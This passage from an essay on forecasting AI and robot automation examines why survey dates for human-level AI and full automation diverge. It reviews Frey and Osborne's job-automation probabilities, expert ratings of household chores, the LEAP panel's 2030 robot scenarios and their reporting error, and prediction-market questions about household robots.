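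The former employee suspects that people used the examples to work out what "all tasks" meant. Someone who has just estimated when AI will be able to play Angry Birds and sort lists may read "every task" as "everything of this kind". The word "task" may also suggest something narrow and well specified, whereas a job includes vague responsibilities. The write-in answers fit this explanation better than the physical one, since much of research and management consists of working out what needs doing.

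A reader of the essay suggests instead that people who see AI as a tool may resist the idea of automating every job, since that includes the chief executive's. But running a company is also a set of tasks, so the same resistance should have led to later forecasts for HLMI too.

The HLMI group seems not to have searched for hard cases. Their median forecast put HLMI 24 years away, sooner than the 27 years the survey found for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which is itself a task. This doesn't prove that individuals contradicted themselves, because most people who forecast HLMI never saw the mathematics question.

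Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extrapolating from those answers gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This method doesn't involve looking for the hardest case either, since respondents consider only their own area.

The example jobs are the most convincing explanation. But switching between the two answer formats moved the HLMI median by 17 years, and a few example jobs would need an effect several times as large to explain the whole gap. It seems more likely that they account for much of it, and that the need for robot bodies and the time adoption takes add to it.

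### Wars, pandemics and other disruptions

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents asked about FAOL could allow for a war or a collapse that stops research, which would justify a later date.

A rough calculation shows how much disruption they would have to expect. Suppose both groups have the same event in mind, and a disaster prevents it for good with probability d. The FAOL curve would then be (1 − d) times the HLMI curve. The 2023 curves are at about 20% for FAOL and 50% for HLMI around 2050, which makes d about 60%. Around 2110 they are at about 50% and 80%, which makes d a little under 40%. But the chance that a disaster has already happened can't fall over time. The explanation works only if respondents thought a catastrophe was likely by mid-century and expected a recovery that took decades.

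The former employee notes that COVID did not set AI back by decades, and doubts that most respondents read the wording closely enough for the missing sentence to matter. The questions about particular jobs also lacked that sentence, and respondents still gave truck driving an early date.

### How to separate the explanations

AI Impacts could test the physical explanation by randomly dividing respondents into four groups. One would date the automation of all non-physical tasks, and another all tasks, with wiring a house and performing surgery as examples. The other two would date the automation of all desk jobs and all jobs. If physical work causes the gap, excluding it should bring the date for jobs close to the date for tasks, and giving physical examples should move the date for tasks into the next century. If the gap comes from how people understand "task" and "job", it should remain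 between the two groups asked only about non-physical work.

Small changes to the same survey could test the other explanations. Half of each group could see the four example jobs and the question about which job will be automated last before the main question, and the other half after it. A random half of respondents could see the sentence about disruption. To check whether respondents are forecasting adoption instead of feasibility, the survey could ask them side by side when machines could do the work and when machines will be doing most of it. The former employee also suggests asking the same people about both HLMI and FAOL, which would show whether they notice the contradiction.

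These groups would not need to be very large. Grace and colleagues tested the 48-year fall in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023 using only the respondents who had supplied years, about half of the total, and the fall was still statistically significant (p = 0.005).

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so one check can be done without a new survey. The former employee proposes testing whether people who were assigned harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI. The same comparison would work for physical tasks. If tasks were assigned at random, more than 600 of the 1,714 people in the HLMI group should have seen at least one of the four physical tasks. If those people gave much later dates for HLMI than the rest, that would suggest that the rest had not considered physical work.

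The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with experts and superforecasters, already includes a question limited to non-physical work. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median was 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times what a human would cost. This is close to ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI, which would fit with ESPAI's respondents having thought only of mental work. But the two surveys had different respondents, took place more than two years apart, and used different standards. To show how much of the gap comes from physical work, the panel would also need to forecast the same standard with physical work included.

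## Expert ratings of which jobs and household chores can be automated

ESPAI's respondents estimated when four particular jobs, and then all jobs, could be automated. Other researchers have asked experts how much of the work in each job or household chore machines could do. Newspapers tend to report the results as forecasts, usually as a percentage of jobs at risk, but most of these ratings have no date. The ratings also differ on whether manual work is among the easiest or the hardest to automate.

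### Seventy labels and nine scores

The most cited ratings come from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). To estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 American occupations, they first rated 70 with a group of machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford. The group read each job's description in O*NET, the American occupations database, and judged whether its tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them. A job got a 1 if the group thought machines could do all of its tasks, possibly after the tasks were simplified, and a 0 otherwise. The group rated only jobs it felt sure about, giving a 1 to 37, including accountants and bus drivers, and a 0 to 33, including surgeons, plumbers and maids.

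To extend the labels to the other 632 jobs, Frey and Osborne needed measurable signs that a job was hard to automate. They argued that three engineering bottlenecks stood in the way, and chose nine scores from the database to represent them:

| Bottleneck | Scores |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
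| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others |

The dexterity scores measure how much dexterity a job requires. Screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges into crates as quickly as possible requires a medium level, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

The perception and manipulation bottleneck is the one that concerns robots. Homes are cluttered and full of irregular objects, whereas warehouses and hospitals already suit large wheeled machines. Robots of the time coped badly with small variations in a task repeated thousands of times a day, and often couldn't recover after dropping something. Their grippers also lacked a human hand's softness and sense of touch. Citing an American robotics roadmap, Frey and Osborne thought these problems were unlikely to be fully solved "in the next decade or two".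 This is the closest they came to a dated forecast about robots, and it was right about the first decade. In 2026, Rivière and Denain found that most robotic handling was still in labs.

### From 70 jobs to 702

The nine scores turn each job into a point in a nine-dimensional space. A Gaussian process classifier gives every point a value, f, on the assumption that jobs close together have similar values. In the version Frey and Osborne chose, the similarity of two jobs is proportional to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between them and ℓ controls how quickly the similarity fades. The classifier then converts f into a probability:

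P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of zero gives a probability of 50%. A job unlike any of the 70 ends up near that value because the classifier has no similar job to compare it with.

To test the method, they trained the classifier on half of the 70 jobs, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one job labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for a simpler linear model. So the labels follow a consistent pattern in the nine scores, but they could still be wrong. If everyone at the workshop overrated machines in the same way, half of the labels would predict the other half just as well.

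### The plumber

Plumbing has roughly the traits that should make a job hard to automate. In O*NET OnLine's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, finger dexterity currently rates 66 out of 100 for importance and manual dexterity 63. Among plumbers, 21% say they work in cramped, awkward positions every day, and another 43% say they do so at least once a week. Their answers average about 3.8 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). The average across 894 occupations is 2.0, according to Singulariki's *Exposed to Cramped Work Space, Awkward Positions*, a web page that republishes the data. Plumbing's social and creative demands are lower, with persuasion rated 31, negotiation 25 and fine arts 4. The 2013 study used older data, and it used the level of dexterity required rather than its importance, so these figures only approximate the classifier's inputs.

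The workshop had labelled plumbers 0, but the classifier gave them a probability of 0.35, or an f of about −0.6. The classifier could depart from the labels because Frey and Osborne treated them as error-prone measurements and let the overall pattern correct them. Plumbers' nine scores probably resemble those of other manual workers whose jobs the group had labelled 1. The classifier moved maids much further, from a label of 0 to a probability of 0.69. Electricians, who had no label, got 0.15, and plumbers' helpers got 0.57. The gap between plumbers and electricians comes entirely from the nine scores, since the classifier had no information about pipes or cables.

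The 0.35 is the estimated probability that plumbing is one of the jobs machines can fully take over, given its scores and the workshop's opinion of 70 jobs. It is not the chance that robots will do a plumber's job by a particular year.

### Why the 47% has no date

Frey and Osborne called a job "high risk" if its probability of automation was at least 0.7. Such jobs accounted for 47% of American employment in 2010, medium-risk jobs for 19% and low-risk jobs for 33%. The 47% is a share of workers, and it depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated it with slightly different employment figures and got 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with a cut-off of 0.9. Maids, at 0.69, fell just below the high-risk cut-off, so the 47% excludes them.

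The timing of the forecast is vague. The workshop considered equipment that already existed, but the published result covers jobs that machines could take over "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne also suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the most probable jobs being automated first. The calculation doesn't support this reading, because nobody at the workshop estimated when anything would happen. A probability of 0.9 rather than 0.8 means only that a job is more like the jobs labelled 1. Elsewhere they are more careful, and say that they do not try to predict how many jobs will actually be automated or how many years the bottlenecks will last.

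A ranking without dates can still be tested by checking whether employment grows more slowly in the jobs at the top than in those at the bottom. Coelli and Borland did this for American employment from 2013 to 2018. High-risk jobs grew by about 7% and the rest by about 11%. An automation probability of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth. But economists had long sorted jobs into routine and non-routine, manual and cognitive. When Coelli and Borland accounted for those categories, the difference fell to 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance, so the probabilities added little to the older categories.

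Five years is a short test period, and employment also depends on wages, demand and regulation, which Frey and Osborne excluded from their estimates. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* is more favourable to this kind of work, reporting that later changes in hiring and wages have partially validated several methods for predicting automation by software and robots.

### Whether dexterity acted as a bottleneck

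For robotics, the most damaging criticism concerns the manual scores. If the need for skilled hands holds automation back, the jobs that demand most dexterity should have low probabilities. These are the average scores that Frey and Osborne reported for each risk group:

| Score | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
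| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |

The low-risk jobs need the least dexterity. They are mostly in management, teaching, health care and engineering, so the classifier seems to have sorted jobs mainly by their social and creative demands. Frey and Osborne expected manipulation to matter most in the middle group, where they placed repair and maintenance work. The cramped-space scores fit that expectation, but the dexterity scores don't.

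Coelli and Borland blame the hand labels, which had no clear relation to any of the three manual scores when each was examined alone. They found more support for the bottleneck when they put all nine scores into a standard logistic model. More manual dexterity and more cramped work then made a label of 1 less likely, though more finger dexterity made it more likely. Seventy jobs are too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping scores with confidence. Still, these results would explain the plumber's middling probability, because awkward manual work would lower it and modest social demands would raise it.

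They also doubt that the workshop participants knew the jobs well. The group rated accountants as fully automatable, although accountants interview staff, interpret a company's performance and design the systems that others use. The group also assumed that big data would be available, ignoring the work of collecting it. Frey and Osborne had tried to limit such errors by labelling only the jobs they were surest of and using the classifier to smooth out mistakes. That helps with isolated errors, but not with a bias that the whole group shared. Researchers then reused the results for Australia, Germany, Japan and many other countries, so errors in the workshop's 70 labels could carry over to those studies.

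### The same jobs, put to 774 people

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, gave the same 70 jobs to 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and 473 readers of the news site The Conversation. Respondents marked the jobs they thought were at risk of automation within two decades, or by about 2037. They also estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, using Müller and Bostrom's definition (machines that can do most human professions), which is less demanding than ESPAI's.

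| Group | Average number of jobs at risk, out of 70 | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29.0 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 31.1 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Readers | 36.5 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The two groups of experts differed by only two jobs, which could be chance. Both marked fewer jobs as automatable than the 37 from the Oxford workshop, even though they could allow for two decades of progress and the workshop had asked about existing machines. This suggests that the workshop's labels were too generous. Respondents who expected machine intelligence sooner marked more jobs, so the counts may largely reflect their general views of AI.

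The readers' median was 37 jobs, the same as the Oxford total. The match may partly reflect how they were recruited, since they reached the survey through an article about a computer beating top poker players that also described the Oxford study. Walsh reports how many jobs each group chose, not which ones, so we can't tell from the survey whether roboticists thought plumbers were safer from automation than other people did.

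### Tasks instead of whole jobs

Asking more people doesn't address the other main criticism, that machines rarely take over a whole job. The economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn pointed out that two people with the same job title may do different tasks. They related the Oxford probabilities to what individual workers said they did, and concluded that only 9% of American jobs were at risk, rather than 47%. Coelli and Borland doubt that differences in tasks account for the lower figure. The data on workers grouped all jobs into just 39 categories, which blurred the differences between occupations, and this seems to explain most of the fall. Stephany and Lorenz (2021) reached a similar view in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, a study of Austria. They found that the choice of statistical model explains much of the disagreement between such estimates, and more than controlling for tasks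 does.

Frey and Osborne acknowledged in 2013 that their method missed cases where machines take over some tasks and leave workers free for others. In *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (2019), Duckworth, Graham and Osborne instead assessed individual tasks rather than entire occupations. They asked 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and AI to rate whether existing technology could automate particular tasks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). They did not ask for forecasts. Each expert saw five jobs and the five most important tasks in each. The survey produced 4,599 ratings, which a statistical model then extended to 2,067 work activities.

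Physical and manual activities were rated the most automatable, averaging 2.96, followed by reasoning and decision-making at 2.44 and coordinating, managing and advising at 2.29. Moravec would have expected something closer to the reverse. Much of the top of the list is textile work, and the model gave sewing clothes and assembling garments the maximum score of 4.00. That score is hard to believe, because a robot that folds plain towels in an industrial laundry was still news in 2026.

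The experts gave "connect electrical components or equipment" a 1, the lowest score, but Duckworth and colleagues' model raised it to 2.69. The researchers mention Moravec's paradox when they discuss this case. The model came within half a point of the experts' combined rating for about 65% of activities, and always guessing the average would have done so for 58%, so its score for any single activity isn't very reliable. When the researchers averaged the activity scores for each job, office and sales work also looked highly automatable, which they contrasted with the usual focus on factories, farms and trucks.

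### Chores at home

All of these ratings leave out unpaid work. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan about 17 kinds of domestic work. The Oxford workshop gave its experts no fixed horizon, but this survey asked what percentage of the time people now spend on each chore could be automated in five years and in ten.

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. It first settled the questions through interviews with ten experts. After the first round, the team asked the experts with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them, and circulated the explanations anonymously. Of the 65 experts, 57 changed at least one answer. The average standard deviation of the ten-year estimates fell from 28 to 24 points, so the experts moved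 closer together but still disagreed widely.

| Chore | Time automatable in 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Using services | 37% | 52% |
| Other shopping | 39% | 50% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Gardening | 27% | 40% |
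| Household and car maintenance | 25% | 36% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Pet care | 21% | 32% |
| Making and mending clothes | 22% | 29% |
| Escorting a child outside | 14% | 24% |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

On average, the experts estimated that 27% of the time spent on these chores could be automated within five years and 39% within ten. They answered between September 2020 and June 2021, so the ten-year figures refer to 2030 or 2031. The 44% for folding is a share of the time spent folding, not the probability that a folding robot will exist. Shopping is probably at the top because "automation" covered any use of AI, and software can choose and order groceries without physically handling them. Household maintenance, the chore on the list most similar to plumbing, is well below cleaning and cooking.

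The five-year deadline has passed, but the forecasts are hard to score. The experts expected that 31% of the time spent on ironing and folding could be automated by about 2026. By then, Weave's first robot could fold common garments, with remote staff stepping in when it failed, but nobody has measured how much of a household's folding time such a robot could save. Time-use surveys would not settle this, because they would measure adoption and the experts were asked about feasibility.

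Many experts considered more than feasibility. The instructions told them to ignore whether people would want the technology, yet most of the written reasons for low childcare figures concerned social acceptance, privacy and the child's development. One expert objected that what companies bring to market depends on what people are likely to use. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that such forecasts are always partly about society. The 21% figure for physical childcare is therefore a poor measure of how hard it would be to build a robot that can change a nappy.

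British experts gave higher figures than Japanese ones: 32% against 24% in five years, and 42% against 36% in ten. Sex made a difference too, in opposite directions in the two countries:

| Group | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| British men | 34% | 46% |
| British women | 28% | 38% |
| Japanese women | 26% | 38% |
| Japanese men | 22% | 35% |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues emphasize the Japanese men's pessimism and suggest that many of them do little housework and so might see little demand for expensive machines. In the ten-year forecasts, British men look like the outliers, since the other three groups are within about three points of each other. Neither interpretation is secure, because the four groups total only 65 people and age may be a confounder. Forecasts differed about as much by occupation as by nationality. The ten-year figure was 35% among experts in corporate research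 labs and start-ups, 40% among academics and 42% among people on the business side, such as investors and marketers.

### Language models and the reversed ranking

In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that jobs with higher wages and education were less likely to be automated. They gave mathematicians a probability of 0.047, application developers 0.042 and writers 0.038, compared with 0.35 for plumbers. Computer programmers were an exception, at 0.48. Later studies of "exposure" to AI have reversed much of this order, with manual trades among the least exposed.

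An exposure score estimates how far AI could help with a job or speed it up, so a job with a high score won't necessarily disappear. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one early version. AI experts judged progress in areas such as image recognition and language modelling, and non-specialists linked those areas to the abilities each occupation needs. According to the review, such general impressions may oversimplify the work. Later studies rated individual tasks against what language models can do.

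Control and valve installers, who fit and repair the devices that regulate flow through pipes, appear in both kinds of study. In 2013 they scored 0.63, almost exactly in the middle of the 702 jobs. Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* gave them an exposure score of 0.13, against a median of 0.36, according to CareerFitter's *Control & Valve Installers & Repairers*. Plumbers also score low, with 12 out of 100 in the commercial rating in Collab365's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* (2026).

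The newer ratings don't show that experts have become more pessimistic about robots. The 2013 question covered any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, while the newer studies mostly cover software that produces text, images or code. Collab365 rates each task partly on whether it requires physical presence, so a plumber scores low almost by definition, and a working robot plumber wouldn't change what a language model can do.

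## Robots in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers both robots and software in the same forecast, unlike software exposure scores, which leave robots out. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute showed panelists three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, each including a different household robot. Even in the scenario with the slowest progress, robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.

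### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three waves, which began in June 2025. In total, 339 experts completed at least one wave: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

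About once a month, the institute sends out five or six questions and asks for forecasts with written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute pays extra prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its median is more likely to come from people changing their minds than from different people replying.

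People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, were overrepresented, making up 28% of the experts who answered compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% instead of 18%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the results barely changed.

The panel's organizers couldn't correct for a shortage of roboticists in the same way, because robotics was not one of their categories. They recruited computer scientists mainly through citation counts and highly rated papers at AI conferences. The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, which eases concern about including economists and policy researchers but doesn't show whether people who build robots would agree with them.

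### Three robots for 2030

These are the physical abilities in the three scenarios:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | Robots make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people and with occasional human guidance | Robots do the same chores in any American home, as fast and reliably as most people and without guidance | Robots work in any home in the world, make the local hot drink, put the dishes away by local custom and fix plumbing problems they meet on the way |
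| Factories | Machines do precise, repetitive tasks that need little adaptability | Robots switch tasks without extensive reprogramming | Robots do the full range of tasks, including those that need the most dexterity |
| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis also go off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

Panelists were told to judge what AI could do, not how widely people used it. An ability counts only if a system with that ability already exists, which is stricter than ESPAI's rule that a top lab could build one within a year. The system must typically be as reliable as a professional, and its computing must cost no more than the professional's pay for the same time. That cost limit suits software better than robots because it leaves out the price of the robot's body. A dishwasher-loading robot with a million-dollar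 body would meet the limit if its computers were cheap to run.

The robot in the moderate scenario is far more capable than the one in the slow scenario. The slow-scenario robot needs a consistent environment. Its owner could keep the cups in the same place and call for help when it gets stuck. The moderate-scenario robot must work in any American kitchen, including untidy ones. Brooks thought that a robot able just to navigate almost any American home would not appear before 2026, even in a lab.

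### What the panel answered

All three groups favoured the moderate scenario. Experts gave the slow one an average of 28% and the rapid one 23%, which leaves about 49% for the moderate one. The groups differed mainly over the rapid scenario:

| Group | Average for "rapid" | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 14% | 5% to 19% |
| Experts | 23% | 10% to 30% |
| Public | 26% | 12% to 35% |

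The institute didn't ask the experts for probabilities or ask about robots separately. Their answers would put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at about 72% if read as probabilities, but they don't show that experts think robots will probably be doing the dishes in any American home by the end of 2030.

### A vote reported as a probability

The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The original report mistakenly presented the result as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and the blogger titotal explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

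An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. In the same way, a panelist's forecast of the 2030 vote can be very different from the probability they give to rapid progress. If p is that probability, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b is the share that would choose it anyway, the expected share is:

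p × a + (1 − p) × b

In an example adapted from titotal, a panelist puts p at 23%, a at 85% and b at 20%. The expected share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. This is the best answer if the institute penalises squared errors, as titotal reports. If it penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely of the two results.

Conversely, a panelist who answers 23% and has the same opinion of the other panelists must think that rapid progress has only about a 5% chance. A panelist who gives the same answer but expects the panel to be unanimous and correct must think the chance is 23%. Nobody asked panelists for a or b, so no one can recover their probabilities from the published figures.

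Panelists may not have answered the question they were given. The descriptions ran to more than three pages and did not repeat the question at the end, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. If most panelists misread it as a question about probability, the original report may have been roughly right by accident.

The institute corrected the report to describe the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger and Connacher Murphy, who work on the panel, defended the design. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score, but the institute can count a vote. Karger added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings.

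Both points are fair, but a scoreable question is not much use if nobody can tell what the answers mean. titotal suggests asking panelists for the probability of each scenario, and then asking how the panel will vote. The institute could learn what people believe from the first answer and score the second.

### Robots and novelists in one package

Panelists' choices among these scenarios would reveal little about their expectations for robots, even if the question were perfectly worded, because the rapid scenario also includes AI that writes prize-winning novels, runs companies and invents cancer treatments. A panelist who expects all of that but doubts the plumbing robot still has to choose a single scenario.

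Some panelists distinguished robotics from the rest of the scenarios. One expected rapid progress in most areas but thought robotics would be closer to the moderate scenario. Another thought the moderate scenario was achievable with existing technology, but was "less sure of the robot part". Their answers presumably reflect their views on software more than on robots, since most of each scenario description is about software.

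Software and robots could easily match different scenarios by 2030. If software matches the rapid scenario while robots still match the slow one, panelists' votes that year will depend on how much weight they give to housework.

### Is the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard also objects that the slow scenario is already very optimistic, and puts the chance of AI having the abilities it describes by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. The scenario is the lowest option, so a panelist who expects no useful household robots has to choose it. Its 28% therefore covers both slow progress as described and anything slower. Bouchard suspects that the scenario also shifts people's sense of what is normal, making a working dishwasher robot seem like the least they could expect.

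Bouchard's evidence about household robots is weaker than the point about the scale. When Bouchard was writing, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. The robot in the slow scenario can be unreliable enough to need help and has only two named chores, so it could well arrive a few years earlier. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thought that a general-purpose humanoid for household chores would take about another decade, but that machine would also be much more capable than the one in the slow scenario. Bouchard's third comparison, the 47% that Lehdonvirta and colleagues' experts gave for dishwashing, is a share of time and not a probability.

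People in the industry were also cautious about general-purpose robots. Fortune (2025) reported that scepticism remained high at a robotics conference in California, even though the event was meant to build enthusiasm. Cosima du Pasquier, whose company works on robots' sense of touch, said that humanoids had "a very, very big hill to climb". By contrast, Metaculus users in mid-2026 gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks would be available for $20,000 by 2030.

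It seems quite likely that by 2030 one robot will be able to load a dishwasher in a few tidy kitchens, with a person on call. Weave was already selling a laundry robot on those terms in early 2026. But the slow scenario also has AI doing "relatively standard tasks" that people did in homes and factories in 2025. If that means most such tasks, it is far harder to achieve than making coffee and loading dishes, and Bouchard's doubts are much more reasonable. The panel's answers can't show which reading the panelists had in mind. The institute could find out by asking for the probability of the dishwasher robot alone, without listing other scenarios.

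### Why panelists doubted the robots

The panelists' written reasons are more informative about robots than their percentages. Murphy and colleagues found that robotics was the limitation panelists agreed on most when they explained their choice of scenario. A roboticist on the panel expected sensors, communication delays and other practical problems to slow progress "regardless of how good the brain is". Other panelists pointed to self-driving cars, which had taken more than 15 years and $100 billion and were still early in their expansion.

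In the same wave, the median expert expected vehicles that need no human driver within their operating area to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024. This is a forecast of adoption, since such cars already carried paying passengers. Panelists who doubted fast growth cited snow, ice and limited manufacturing capacity.

The experts were very unsure about this percentage. When Murphy and colleagues averaged the experts' probability distributions, the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 7% to 46% of trips. About 53% of the variance came from individual experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 47% from disagreement between experts. Knowing whose central estimate was right would therefore remove only about half of the uncertainty.

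Panelists also forecast employment in five manual occupations, including electricians, welders and construction labourers. They did not generally expect significant losses in these jobs by 2030. Many thought complex physical work would be among the last to be automated, and one wrote that these jobs were safe "short of advanced post-AGI robotics". Employment is an imperfect guide to what robots can do, however, because some panelists expected data-centre construction to create manual jobs, which could hide losses to automation elsewhere.

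### The robotics wave and the date for AGI

LEAP has since run a wave on robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) lists robotics ahead of the economy, security and AI research among the recent topics. Wave 4 covered AI research, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. If the list runs from newest to oldest, robotics was Wave 7, fielded shortly before April 2026. The scenario answers from 2025 can't replace that wave's results, because they mix robots with software and panelists may have changed their minds since. In Wave 8, for example, experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 somewhat higher than they had nine months earlier.

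Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

This time the institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then predicted the year, assuming that this happens. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier.

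Those years assume that the panel does come to agree. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it will gives an overall chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so experts see an even chance by the late 2050s rather than by 2050. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different answers, but it puts the panel about a decade later than ESPAI's 2047 for machines that can do every task. The panel may also take some time to agree that AGI has arrived, which would make the date later still.

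A system could meet this definition without being able to pick up a cup, so estimating how far robots will trail cognitive AI requires a separate robot forecast as well as the 2050 date.

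## Household and humanoid robot questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus and Manifold both have questions about the development of a "reliable and general household robot". Unlike LEAP's scenarios, these questions cover only the robot. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2032. On Manifold, traders bet on whether such a robot will exist before 2030, and in December 2025 the price implied a 49% chance.

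### What the household robot must do

Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* resolves as a yes if a robot meets these conditions before 1 January 2030:

- It finds its own way around a variety of homes. It avoids furniture and pets, gets through doorways and between levels, copes with carpet, tile and wood, and handles fragile objects safely.
- It does at least five of six chores: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, tending houseplants and basic pet care.
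- It learns the household's routines, follows specific instructions and responds to spoken and unspoken cues.
- It does each chore at least as well as most people and takes no more than five times as long.
- It fails at a chore no more than 5% of the time. A failure is an error that a person must fix before the result is even minimally satisfactory.
- It recognises dangers such as electrical hazards and fire risks.
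- Independent reviews, testimonials or case studies show it working in real homes, with very satisfied users.

The failure limit is probably the hardest condition to meet, because it applies to a whole load of washing. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts. At that rate per garment, a robot would fold only 36% of 20-garment loads without a mistake. To fold 95% of loads without a mistake, it would have to fold 99.7% of garments correctly. Sunday's 99.1% success rate, if it is per garment, would mean 83% of loads. The real requirement is a little lower, because a load with one crumpled shirt may still be acceptable.

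The speed limit, five times as long as a person takes, is much easier to meet. According to Epoch AI, robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, so the faster ones are already within it. The limit is also sensible for a home, where a robot can work while its owner is out.

The conditions don't fully specify what counts as a complete chore. Laundry includes sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting clothes away. When the company Figure released a video of its Figure 03 humanoid in October 2025, one trader thought it showed nearly all of these steps except ironing. Another replied that an edited promotional video was weak evidence that the robot could reliably do any of them in a real home. The question's creator will settle such disputes, possibly after consulting experts.

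The conditions don't mention price or require the robot to be on sale. One trader wanted to limit the price to the cost of hiring people for five years, but others had already bet on the published conditions. Another argued that there can't be satisfied users without customers, but people can also hire a robot. Live Science's *Have your say* describes a San Francisco company, Tau Robotics, that began letting residents hire robots in 2026 for vacuuming, wiping counters and taking out the rubbish. The question is therefore about feasibility, but the evidence must come from real homes. A robot that cost $1 million could count, and one trader expected roughly that kind of machine to come first.

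### A 20-point difference between the sites

Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of a household robot by April 2029 and a 50% chance by August 2032. A straight line between those dates gives about 30% by the start of 2030, roughly 20 percentage points below the probability on Manifold. The exact month of the 50% date means very little, since another Metaculus reading that autumn, with the same 53 forecasters, put it at April 2032. However, a shift of a few months would not close the gap with Manifold.

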